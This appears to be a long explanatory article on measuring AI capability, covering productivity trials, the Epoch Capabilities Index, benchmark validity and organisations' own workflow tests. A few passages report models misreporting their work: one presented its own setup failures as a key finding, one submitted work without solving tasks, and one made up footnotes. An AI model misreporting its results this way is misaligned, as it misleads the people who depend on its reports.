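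Becker and colleagues think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but they consider their data very weak evidence of the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. If developers can partly predict where AI will help, the tasks they held back from the experiment would have raised the average speed-up. The slowdown found in early 2025 is good evidence about the developers and tools studied then, but a poor guide to late 2026.

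METR has since piloted a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because there was only one task, participants could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But that task had a clear measure of success, and the pilot did not compare either model with working without AI.

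### From faster coding to merged work

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 companies as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but only part of that gain showed up in the amount of software produced. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

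This fits with METR's maintainer study. If agents produce patches that pass tests but need more work, in most companies another developer has to find the faults. The need for this review may also help explain why a better model doesn't always lead to more finished work.

On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks its users had to go back to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that the switch barely changed how much work developers got merged, and that starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference than moving to a better one.

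The evidence is second-hand, and the period was short. A small fix and a major feature also each count as one merged pull request, so developers could have been doing harder work with Fable 5 without the count rising. Still, if Fable 5's 6.4-point lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified had meant a large gain in everyday output, the count should have shown some drop.

### People with AI, and agents alone

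A trial of people working with AI includes time that SWE-bench Verified leaves out, such as time spent writing instructions, waiting, and reviewing and repairing patches. It can also capture benefits that the benchmark misses. For example, a patch that fails the tests may still lead a developer to the right file and save half an hour. Developers can also choose when to use AI, whereas the agent must attempt every task in the benchmark.

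Trials can also measure whether the time saved was valuable. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about their speed and about the value of their work to their team or managers. The two can differ a lot if AI makes it easy to do unneeded work, such as adding a minor feature because it now takes ten minutes.

But a trial's result also depends on the people in it. When developers are slower with AI, the model may be weak, or they may be using it badly or checking its output more than they need to, and a trial alone can't easily show which. Trials are also slow and expensive, and by the time the results appear, most of the participants may have moved on to better tools. By contrast, a tester can run a new model on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks within days of its release and compare it with older models on the same tasks.

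Benchmarks for agents working alone are also better than supervised trials for finding out whether a person is needed at all. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR reports that public models can complete some software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. A trial in which a developer supervises every step can't establish that, because the developer might have rescued the agent. But when an agent succeeds half the time, someone still has to work out which attempts succeeded, and measuring how long that takes requires a trial.

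## One model's results across many benchmarks

Trials with real users take months, so people who want to compare models sooner usually look at scores on many benchmarks. Many scores are more informative than one because errors that differ from test to test partly cancel in an average, and the separate scores show where a model is strong or weak.

Suppose a typical test mismeasures a model's ability by 4 points, and the errors are unrelated. The average of nine such tests would typically be off by 4/√9, or about 1.3 points. But errors are often related. If the errors of any two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the average of nine would typically be off by about 3 points, and adding more tests would not bring that below about 2.8.

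Benchmarks that share a flaw tend to mislead in the same direction. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both grade patches with tests from old pull requests, and auditors found faulty tests in both, so a high score on SWE-bench Pro adds fairly little evidence that maintainers would merge a model's patches. Benchmarks that measure nearly the same skill also add little, even if they have no flaws. Another multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science would mostly repeat GPQA Diamond, but models with almost equal scores on GPQA Diamond scored further apart on the new physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*.

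### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average would be misleading because models are tested on different benchmarks, and a model with results mainly on easy ones would come out too high. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the index used 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

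Examiners have the same problem when students sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index borrows their solution, item response theory. It works like this:

1. Each model gets one number for its ability, which is its ECI.
2. Each benchmark gets a difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score about 50%.
3. Each benchmark also gets a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point.
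4. A computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores.

The slope depends on how much the items vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, but the benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that items of very different difficulty cover a wider range, but the results are noisier because there are few items at each level.

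Epoch AI's formula for the expected score is:

expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1.

Three maths benchmarks in Epoch AI's data show how tests can share a common scale. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a US high-school competition. GPT-5 got 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder. GPT-4 has no FrontierMath score in this data and GPT-5 has no GSM8K score, but both have OTIS Mock AIME scores, so the other two benchmarks can be compared through it.

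### A worked example

Two models' scores on the competition problems are enough for a rough version of that benchmark's curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and scored 7%. Claude Opus 4 has an ECI of 139.94 and scored 60%. Rearranging the formula gives ln(score/(1 − score)) = *α*(*C* − *D*), so:

- For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ln(0.07/0.93) = −2.587.
- For Claude Opus 4, ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405.

These values are 2.992 apart and the two abilities are 9.94 apart, so the slope is 2.992/9.94, or 0.301. Claude Opus 4's ability is then 0.405/0.301, or about 1.3 points, above the benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty must be about 138.6.

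The curve can now predict other models' scores. OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 144.25, and 0.301 × (144.25 − 138.6) is 1.70. The expected score is σ(1.70), or 85%, and o3 scored 84%. For GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150, the curve predicts 97%, ten points above its actual score.

Epoch AI fits its curves to all the available scores, so they should be better than this one, but individual models still score well above or below them. Grok-3 mini has almost the same ECI as Claude Opus 4 but scored 18 points higher on the competition problems, at 78%.

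The example also shows why a saturated benchmark stops being useful. On this curve, models with ECIs of 160 and 174 would both score more than 99%, and a single wrong answer could reverse their order.

Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between models are informative. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Some of these results come from developers, who may publish only favorable ones, so Epoch AI adds its own runs and results from independent leaderboards.

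That doesn't help if a developer has tuned a model for the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open models do this more aggressively. If so, their models are further behind the best closed ones than they appear on the index.

### The Bayesian version

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models.

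The old method estimated a single best set of abilities, difficulties and slopes. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeated the calculation on random resamples of the scores and measured how much the estimates varied. A Bayesian calculation starts with a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope, and gives more weight to combinations that would make the observed scores likely. This gives a range of plausible abilities for each model. To compare two models, Epoch AI can add up the weight of the combinations in which one has the higher ability.

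Stewart reported on November 11 that GPT-6 Astra was 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The first comparison is close to undecided, since there is a 28% chance that Opus 5.5 is the better model. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

These probabilities depend on the assumption that one number can describe a model's general ability. They probably also leave out errors that affect many benchmarks at once, such as widespread tuning for tests.

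The S-curve never quite reaches 100%, so the calculation has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argued that the index depends noticeably on which value is used. The rough curve for the competition problems suggests why, since a model must be about 15 points above the benchmark's difficulty to expect 99% and about 23 points above it to expect 99.9%.

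### What the overall score hides

Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate the model's ability from its scores in that field alone. A software score of 164 therefore means the model does as well on software benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 164.

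Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave these figures when Epoch AI first scored the model:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. Someone who chose a coding tool by the general index would have picked the model with the lower software score. The later 99% probability is about general ability, so it doesn't resolve this.

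Neither gap is large. Epoch AI estimates that the best general score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, so a 3-point gap is less than three months of progress.

A model's published score can also change while the model stays the same. By October 23, Stewart reported Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and by November 11 Astra's score had risen from its original 166 to 169. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together as new results arrive, and the November change of method may have contributed. Astra's original 166 and Fable 5.1's later 166 therefore don't show that the models are equally good.

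### A profile of GPT-6 Astra

Astra's results on individual tests are more detailed than its three index scores. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Artificial Analysis, *TheoPhysEval*, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, which also includes results from OpenAI's charts and the ARC Prize Foundation.

| Test | What the model has to do | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
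| TheoPhysEval | Solve new physics problems | 98% | Chandra and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Make large changes to open-source software | 74.1% | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate ordinary computer programs | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out business workflows | 69% | Artificial Analysis |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Solve unfamiliar abstract puzzles | 62.7% | ARC Prize Foundation |

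Astra scores highest on the two science tests. The percentages aren't on a common scale, and the office tests may contain harder tasks, so these scores don't show that Astra is better at science than at office work.

The scaffold can also affect a score more than the subject being tested does. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while the ARC Prize Foundation got 62.7% with a neutral scaffold. The foundation attributes the gap to OpenAI's software, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning available between steps. Abstract puzzles would appear as Astra's greatest strength in a profile that used OpenAI's figure, but as its greatest weakness in one that used the foundation's.

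Even on coding alone, it is unclear whether Astra or Fable 5.1 is better. In OpenAI's charts, Astra leads by 74.1% to 67.4% on DeepSWE and by less on Terminal-Bench 4.0. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, which gives Astra's score a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so its lead there could be chance. The two models are almost level on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, at 67.0 and 67.2. Fable 5.1 scores 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, for which OpenAI hasn't published a figure.

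The percentage of correct answers doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured this on factual questions that models didn't answer correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer to 92% of these questions, and its successor, Astra, to 51%.

### Tests of whole assignments

Some newer tests give a model an entire piece of work, and they differ in what counts as success. OpenAI's GDPval uses assignments from 44 occupations. People in each occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score usually reported is the share of assignments on which they rate the model's work at least as good.

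The Remote Labor Index, from CAIS and Scale AI, tests models on the kinds of projects that clients pay freelancers to do. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. A score of 50% would mean that the model completed half of the projects to that standard, whereas 50% on GDPval would mean that it matched or beat the professional half the time.

The acceptance standard is closer to what a customer needs to know than a comparison with a professional's work. A model can win a comparison because the professional's work was mediocre, or lose one even though a client would have paid for its work. Comparisons are still useful when there is no obvious pass mark, as with a report or a presentation.

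In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office assignments, graders score the work against rubrics. They also compare different models' work directly and convert the results into Elo ratings. Astra's overall rating is about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so by the standard Elo formula it would win about 63% of comparisons between the two. Astra's analysis improved but its presentation got worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol still leads all models on presentation. A company that wants polished slides might prefer the older model.

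Time can matter as much as quality in computer use, but the number of tasks completed doesn't show how long each one took. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI estimates that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

### Broad claims and single pass rates

The developer often chooses which tests appear in a model's profile. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine coding benchmarks from the developers' own reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest leading models when the study was done in October. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports, and five of the nine appear in only one.

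Berndt and colleagues then asked what ability each benchmark is supposed to measure, leaving out one with too little published information. They found an explicit statement of the ability for only two of the other eight, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual. For the other six, one of the researchers inferred it from the task descriptions, using labels such as "software development capability" and "web development capability".

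Seven of the eight benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of tasks solved, and for five of them it is the only main measure. The other three go somewhat further:

- FrontierCode adds a weighted rubric score, which drops to zero if the patch fails any essential criterion.
- SWE-Atlas also uses rubrics, for instance to judge whether reorganised code is easy to maintain.
- Vibe Code Bench has a browser agent try out finished web applications. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed.

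Berndt and colleagues argue that passing tests can be evidence that a model is skilled at writing code, but doesn't establish that it can understand requirements, design a system, or review or maintain code. They don't claim that any of the benchmarks is invalid. Their study is preliminary, and the broad labels are partly their own, which weakens the criticism that benchmark makers claim too much. Still, if the makers never named the ability they meant to measure, a reader can't judge whether the tasks cover it.

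A single pass rate may be enough if the tasks cover the whole ability and the grader is good. Five numbers from a narrow set of tasks would still describe only those tasks. The more practical problem is that outsiders often can't break the pass rate down. Of the seven benchmarks whose tasks the researchers could inspect, only two record each task's difficulty, and four record the programming language. A company that works mainly in Java may be unable to tell how a model did on the Java tasks.

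### Choosing benchmarks by the work they require

Labels such as "bug fixing" are a poor guide to whether two coding benchmarks measure the same thing. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks by the shape of the reference solution. They describe each solution in three ways:

- Spread is how widely the changes are scattered over files and folders.
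- Novelty is the number of lines added, divided by the number added or removed.
- Centrality is how connected, frequently edited and complex the affected code is.

The fix for Augustin's Django ticket adds two lines to one file and removes none, so its novelty is 1. The fix for usernames with an invisible line break replaces two lines with two others, so its novelty is 0.5. Even an added comment counts toward novelty, so the metric does not measure originality.

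Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three measures, even though both consist mainly of bug fixes. The three benchmarks for adding features differed partly because of how they were built. FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines of working code, and the agent must restore the lost functionality, while FeatBench uses only changes that neither add nor delete a function. Some of the differences may be modest, because the researchers' threshold for a difference included effects that statisticians usually call small.

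Shayanfar and colleagues also ran six combinations of model and scaffold on every task. Agents tended to succeed on changes that were less spread out and involved less central code. A company whose programmers mostly edit heavily used shared code should therefore expect less from an agent than its score on a benchmark full of small, isolated fixes would suggest.

The study recommends that a team calculate the same profile for changes it has already finished, then look for benchmark tasks that resemble them. This seems sensible for narrowing down a long list of benchmarks. It works less well for deciding which new requests to give an agent, because the shape of a solution isn't known until it has been written. The comparison also leaves out differences outside the code, such as how clearly the team writes its requests.

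### When one number is enough

A combined index is better for tracking progress over several years than a single benchmark, which usually saturates within one to three years and so can't show whether progress is speeding up over a longer period. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of software tasks that models could complete in METR's tests.

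An index can also reveal a change in the pace of progress sooner. In simulations in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the method detected a doubling of that pace within two to three months, though real scores are probably messier than simulated ones. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174, above the earlier trend, but one model isn't enough to establish an acceleration.

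A trend can be accurate even if some individual scores are wrong. If a flawed benchmark raises every model's score by the same amount, the measured rate of improvement stays the same. The trend becomes misleading if the error grows over time, for example because developers tune each new generation more heavily for benchmarks. Averaging in more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't remove that error.

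Someone choosing a tool doesn't need a ranking over 41 benchmarks, most of which may have little to do with the job. A specialised model can have a low ECI and still be the best at its speciality. The index also leaves out price. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable 5.1's score on coding tasks for about 40% less money, and that saving could easily outweigh a 3-point difference in a software index.

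A high overall score also doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a particular job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the ECI, but Hong (2026) tested both on Epoch AI's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that neither met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

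## Evaluations built from an organisation's own work

Epoch AI's tasks are an example of a workflow evaluation, a test that an organisation builds from its own tasks, tools and standards. Its purpose is narrower than a public benchmark's because the organisation only needs to find out whether a model does its own work well enough to use. It matters little whether the result is useful to anyone else.

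### Three tasks in February

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes Epoch AI's first, small attempt at this kind of evaluation, in which one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand three tasks over to AI agents. Ho reasoned that benchmark makers favour tidy tasks with definite answers because they need to run tests quickly, often and automatically. Ho accepted less rigour in order to test real work, and judged whether each result was good enough to use. Each task took 30 to 60 minutes of Ho's time.

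One task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty settings. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its forecasts were far from the original's. Another task was to write an article about a forecasting survey. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, and still found it easier to start again than to fix the remaining errors.

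The third task, copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, is dull work that takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, got the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. Someone listing the hard parts of a researcher's job would probably have left this task out.

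### Eleven tasks in October

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), part of a series called the Epoch Automation Reports, describes a larger version. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Stewart adds that each model got about as much context as a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results with rubrics based on its standards for staff.

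Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would be content to automate a task if a model scored 100% on it. Hong and colleagues write that if a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes.

The share of rubric items a model meets is different from the share of tasks it finishes. If a rubric has ten items and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). Real items aren't independent, since a model that interprets an assignment correctly will tend to meet many of them together. But a model can still average 65% without finishing a single task to the required standard.

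The items that models miss may also be the hard ones. In the research tasks, models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. GPT-6 Astra did run a pilot experiment that tested other models, but it set the token budget, the limit on how much text each model could use, too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

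To fix this, a researcher would have to raise the limit, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions. One mistake in the setup therefore spoils most of the work after it, even if that work would earn marks for clear writing and correct arithmetic. A hurried reviewer could also miss the mistake, because "models often fail to answer" sounds plausible.

Fable 5.1's graphic was more obviously flawed. The model had many examples of Epoch's style, but it crammed too much information into one chart to communicate any of it well. A human designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at picking up patterns from examples or using judgement. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

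Hong and colleagues suggest that results like these may help explain why AI has had less economic effect than people would expect from benchmark scores. That's plausible, but "rejected or revised" is a demanding standard. Ho usually gets many comments from colleagues on a draft article, so human drafts at Epoch need revision too. Grading some of those drafts on the same rubrics would show how much of the missing 35% is a gap between models and people.

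### The chart task and the November results

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch has now partly automated this step in its daily work. That success rate was good enough, presumably because a person can quickly check a simple chart and ask for another if it's wrong.

Removing the task also changes what the average measures. If evaluators drop each task as soon as a model can do it, the score covers only work that AI can't yet do. It could stay near 65% for years while Epoch automated one task after another, so a list of retired tasks is at least as informative as the score.

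None of the six models in Hong's November test, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees. By Stewart's figures, Fable 5.2 is 8 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's public index, which is more than half a year of progress at the recent rate. A gain of that size didn't change the result of Hong's test, though a pass-or-fail result can't show whether the newer models came closer to the standard.

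### Choosing the tasks

An organisation that wants its own test can start with a record of work people have finished, such as closed support tickets or delivered reports. Asking staff to list typical tasks is quicker, but they tend to remember the interesting ones and describe them more clearly than the original requests did. Each request in the test should stay as vague as it was. If the person who did the work could ask what the request meant, the model should be able to ask too.

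A random sample from this record will consist mostly of routine tasks, as it should, because those take up most of the working hours. But it may contain none of the rare tasks where a mistake has serious consequences. Evaluators can add some of those deliberately, but should report the results separately or weight them by how often the tasks occur, so that the average still reflects the organisation's actual mix of work.

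### Tools, context and standards

The model needs the software, permissions and files that an employee would have, including style guides and past examples. Giving it only the relevant documents makes the test too easy, since finding the right document among hundreds is often part of the work.

Ho's near miss with the newsletter is a good reason to use copies of live systems. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one way to do this. Each task sets up a small simulated company with customer records, emails and spreadsheets, and gives the agent a request that a real employee might get. The grader checks only the data the agent leaves behind, not its reply. Zapier, which sells automation software, simulates 47 apps. Few organisations would build that many, but a test copy of one customer database may be enough.

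Checking the data stops an agent from earning credit for merely saying that it has finished. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review of how to test and run coding agents, describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them. A test should also check the agent's reply if people will act on it, because an agent that fails to update a record causes much less trouble if it admits the failure than if it reports success.

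Evaluators should write down what counts as acceptable work before they see any output, because otherwise they can easily lower their standards when an answer is fluent. It helps to separate conditions that the work must meet from qualities that improve it, as FrontierCode's rubrics do. For Astra's pilot experiment, "the models had enough tokens to answer" would be essential, but the colours in the charts would not. Experienced employees should then do a few of the tasks under the same rules. If they fail, the rubric is probably too strict or the instructions too vague.

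An organisation also needs to decide in advance how much help the model will get. Ho commented on two drafts, while the models in October worked alone. Feedback on drafts suits a test of a writing assistant, while working alone suits a test of an agent that will run overnight.

### Checking the graders

Reading every result takes people a long time, so organisations often want a model to grade the results. Jarmak recommends that people first label a reference set to compare the model's grades with.

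The percentage of matching verdicts can make a poor grader look good. In one of Jarmak's examples, two graders judge 100 pieces of work. They both pass 85 and both fail 5, and they disagree about the other 10, five in each direction. That's 90% agreement. But each of them passes 90% of the work, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is then:

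kappa = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If one of these graders is a person and the other a model, the model gave a failing grade to only five of the ten pieces of work that the person failed.

A reference set also needs enough defective items. Jarmak describes a collection of 1,000 items: 950 routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A proportional sample of 100 has only two defective items, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 items of each kind, missing one defective item changes the rate by 2.5 points.

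The results from such a sample need to be reweighted by how common each kind of item is. Suppose the grader is right about 39 of 40 routine items, 30 of 40 borderline ones and 28 of 40 defective ones. Its accuracy is 81% before reweighting and 96% after. For an organisation worried about bad work getting through, the relevant figure is instead the 12 of 40 defective items that the grader passed.

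A model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, so the reference set should include real mistakes by the models being tested. Human graders also need checking, because even experienced ones can disagree as often as the researchers in *TASTE* did.

### Repeats, costs and serious errors

Each task needs several runs, for the same reasons as on a public benchmark, and evaluators should record what every run costs. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) did both in a test of 17 models on 21 tasks for Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. With three runs per task, each model had 63 chances:

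| Model | Runs solved | Cost of all 63 runs | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | 9.7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | 6.8 minutes |

The first two would have tied on accuracy alone. Across the repeats, Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, so three of its five failures came from the remaining task. The other two failures came from one or two tasks, so it solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. A team that could recognise in advance the kind of task it always failed would find that it succeeds on more than 92% of the others.

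The difference in price is small next to the cost of people's time. Fable 5.1 cost about $1.30 per solved run and Opus 5 about $2.10. If a developer costs $60 an hour, ten minutes of review costs $10. The time people spend on review and repair is therefore usually the most important cost to record.

Some errors also matter much more than others. In one test case from *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from the data company Surge AI, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, because owners must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale.

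The answer to Anna's question was right, and a rubric that counts all items equally would deduct very little for omitting the deadline. But home sales often fall through, and a client who didn't know about the deadline could lose the whole tax break. Evaluators can record how much harm each error is likely to cause, as well as the number of errors.

### Unseen and fresh tasks

Staff will improve their prompts and instructions as they see where a model fails. They should do this on one part of the task set and keep the rest for a final check. If a setup then succeeds on 80% of the tasks used for tuning and 55% of the others, 55% is the better forecast of its success rate on new tasks.

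The agent must also not have access to the finished human version. Epoch publishes much of its work, so an agent with web access might find the article or chart it is supposed to produce. Tasks from the last few weeks, or ones whose results were never shared outside the organisation, are safer.

The set will also go out of date as the work changes. When evaluators replace some tasks, they should run an old model on the new set, so that they can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or an easier test. They should also run the retired tasks occasionally, because an update can make a model worse at something it used to do well.

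### What a success rate is worth

Here is an invented example, which extends the earlier calculation about a developer fixing a bug. A task takes a person 60 minutes. If a model does it, someone spends 10 minutes reviewing the result and, if it isn't acceptable, another 60 minutes repairing it. When *p* is the share of results that are acceptable:

expected time with AI = 10 + (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes

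At *p* = 0.65, this comes to 31 minutes, or about half the time the task takes by hand. Under these assumptions, AI saves time whenever more than one result in six is acceptable.

Epoch's 65% can't be used as *p* in this formula, because it is a share of rubric items and *p* is a share of whole tasks. If no result is acceptable and each needs a full repair, the task takes 70 minutes, ten more than without AI. But work that meets most of a rubric may be quicker to repair. Even if every result fails, AI saves time if the average repair takes less than 50 minutes.

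The choice is sensitive to the other numbers as well. Each row below changes the example, with *p* at 0.65 except in the second row:

| Assumption | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|
| Original example | 31 minutes |
| No result is acceptable | 70 minutes |
| Review takes 45 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Repair takes 150 minutes | 62.5 minutes |
| Reviewers miss a fifth of failures, and each costs 10 hours later | About 69 minutes |

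Reviewing an agent's work is likely to take a long time when the reviewer has to redo most of it, for example by reading every source in a research report. Repairing it can take longer than the original task when the agent has already changed customer records or sent emails, because someone has to undo the damage first.

An undetected error adds ten times as much time as one that reviewers catch. If 35% of results fail and reviewers miss a fifth of those failures, 7% of all results go out with an error. Reviewers catch the failures in the other 28% and repair each in an hour. With 10 minutes for every result and 600 minutes for each undetected error, the expected time per result is 10 + 0.28 × 60 + 0.07 × 600, or 68.8 minutes. Undetected errors account for 42 of those minutes.

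A fair comparison also has to count people's serious mistakes. If 3% of the tasks people do by hand contain an error that adds 10 hours, their true average is 78 minutes per task. Adding the same error rate to the repairs brings the AI figure to about 74 minutes, so AI is slightly faster again. An organisation that has never measured its own error rate can't tell whether AI is faster for its work.

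### Objections

Eleven tasks are very few, and most organisations will struggle to build many more. How much that matters depends on the decision. Suppose 13 of 20 results are acceptable. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 43% to 82%, which is too wide to rank two good models. But in the original example, the expected time is 44 minutes at 43% and 21 minutes at 82%, so AI saves time either way.

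Small tests are bad at finding rare errors. If 7% of results contain a serious error that reviewers would miss, a sample of 20 results has a 23% chance of containing none. Where such errors would be ruinous, evaluators need either many more tasks or tasks chosen to provoke them, and it would be sensible to keep a full human check even after a good result.

Grading is also subjective. Ho alone decided whether the results in February were good enough, and staff who fear for their jobs or are excited about AI may be biased without noticing. It helps to mix in human work and not tell graders which is which, as METR did with its maintainers. But some of the subjectivity is unavoidable, and even appropriate, because a designer at Epoch has to make charts that Epoch considers clear.

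The amount of work involved is a harder objection to answer, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their approach takes more than most standard benchmarks. Suppose that building a test takes 40 hours and grading three runs of 20 tasks takes 10 hours per model, so that testing two models takes 60 hours. If AI saves 29 minutes per task, as in the original example, an office recovers that time after about 124 tasks. An office that does the task 20 times a day would need just over six working days. One that does it weekly would need more than two years and would do better with an informal trial like Ho's.

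Results from one organisation's test are also hard to compare with results from another's. A 65% at Epoch and a 65% at a law firm come from different tests, so neither can confirm the other. This matters little to the organisation that built the test, but it makes such tests a weak basis for claims about AI in general.

A deeper problem is that the tasks come from the way people work now. Copying an article between two websites is a task at Epoch only because its publishing tools don't work together, and a short program might remove the need for it. An agent that fails to copy the article through the websites might still be able to write that program. A test made from old tasks also leaves out work that nobody attempted because it would have taken too long by hand.

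Automating one task can change which other tasks matter. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, for which staff prepare questions in advance. If a model wrote better questions, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation, which a test of question-writing would not cover. So a model could pass every task in a workflow evaluation and still leave much of the job to people.

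### Using public benchmarks alongside private tests

Public benchmarks are most useful for making a shortlist, because other people have already paid to run them on dozens of models. A company that builds websites in Rails could begin with Kryukov and Petrov's results, and one that needs mathematics or general coding could use the separate indexes that Lee compared. Two or three models that do well on relevant tests at an acceptable price are enough for a private trial. In the expense example above, each extra model would add ten hours of grading.

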